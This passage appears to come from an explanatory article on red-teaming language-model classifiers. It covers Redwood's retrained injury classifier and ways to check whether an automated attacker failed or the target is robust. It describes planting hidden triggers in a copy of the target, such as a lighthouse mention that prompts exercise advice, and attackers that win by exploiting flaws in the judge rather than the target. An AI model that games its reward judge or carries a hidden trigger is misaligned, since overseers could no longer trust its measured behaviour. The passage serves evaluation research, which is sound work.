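Retraining roughly doubled the effort needed to break the classifier, and the remaining failures tended to be less blatant. On ordinary examples, retraining made no measurable difference. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were there from the start and that retraining introduced few new ones.

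The lead author told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The classifier had become harder to fool with the kinds of attack used in training, but other kinds would probably still work. The contractors relied on a handful of strategies, so they almost certainly missed some weaknesses. The definition of injury was also so broad that many failures were borderline cases. Redwood later concluded that its first announcement had been too positive.

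Doubling the search time to 26 minutes is useful, but the classifier is still far from unbreakable. The project also shows why developers shouldn't rely only on a low failure rate on ordinary examples. By that measure, the first classifier would have looked nearly perfect, and the retraining would have seemed to achieve nothing.

### Checks that separate the explanations

The easiest check is to record the share of informative groups throughout training. If there were none, the attacker learned nothing from a yes-or-no reward, and its final score reflects little more than the starting model. If there were many but the success rate never rose, the differences within groups may have been noise from the judge or the target. Rescoring the same attacks on new replies from the target would show whether some attacks are consistently better than others.

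A developer can also plant weaknesses in a copy of the target, for example by training it to recommend daily exercise whenever a page mentions a lighthouse. If the attacker never finds this weakness, its failure against the real target is weak evidence that the target has no weaknesses that are equally hard to find. By planting several weaknesses, some easier to trigger than others, the developer can roughly estimate how rare a weakness can be before the attacker misses it. Even an attacker that finds them all may miss natural weaknesses of a different kind. If the attacker misses a planted weakness that it should trigger in every batch, the scoring code is probably broken.

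A second judge helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. In the example with a 0.1% success rate, 91% of the rewards were false. If a second judge has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, and an attack is rewarded only when both judges accept it, the false share drops to 10%. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes, the share stays at 91%. A judge trained on the first one's verdicts is therefore a poor choice, and one based on written rules or trained on human labels is likely to be better.

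When an attacker fails, trying other attackers tests whether the target is robust or the attacker was too weak. The attackers should differ in their starting model, their training and the strategies they know, because copies of one attacker may miss the same weaknesses. Some should be people. A single success proves that the target has a weakness, but further failures only make a weakness less likely for the kinds of attack tried.

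Human review is the best available way to decide whether an attack really succeeded, and it is most useful when it covers both rewarded and unrewarded attempts. Reviewing 50 rewarded attacks would be enough to show that about nine in ten were false successes. Finding successes that the judge missed takes more work because, in the same example, there are only 5 among nearly 99,000 unrewarded attempts. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers are more likely to find them among attempts that scored just below the threshold.

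The rule of three also implies that reviewers would have to check about 3,150 failed attacks without finding a false positive to be confident that a judge flags fewer than one failure in 1,050. The failures should be recent ones from the trained attacker, because a judge can be less accurate on new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

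People also find attack texts harder to judge than ordinary ones. Ziegler and colleagues' reviewers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary examples but on 10.2% of those written to fool the classifier. In the final test, contractors tried to write texts describing an injury that the classifier would miss, and 16% of these texts turned out not to describe an injury. The team had two people label each text and a third settle disagreements, which is a sensible minimum when the result depends on a small number of successful attacks.

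Once reviewers find a pattern among the false wins, the developer can correct the judge and test whether the attacker's advantage remains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends reporting whether a behaviour persists after closing the loophole that rewarded it, along with the number of independent training runs and the rule for deciding what counts as exploiting the reward. If the success rate falls sharply when the judge stops rewarding one irrelevant feature, the attacker had mostly found a weakness in the judge. If the rate barely changes, and reviewers agree with the remaining verdicts, the developer has good evidence of a weakness in the target.
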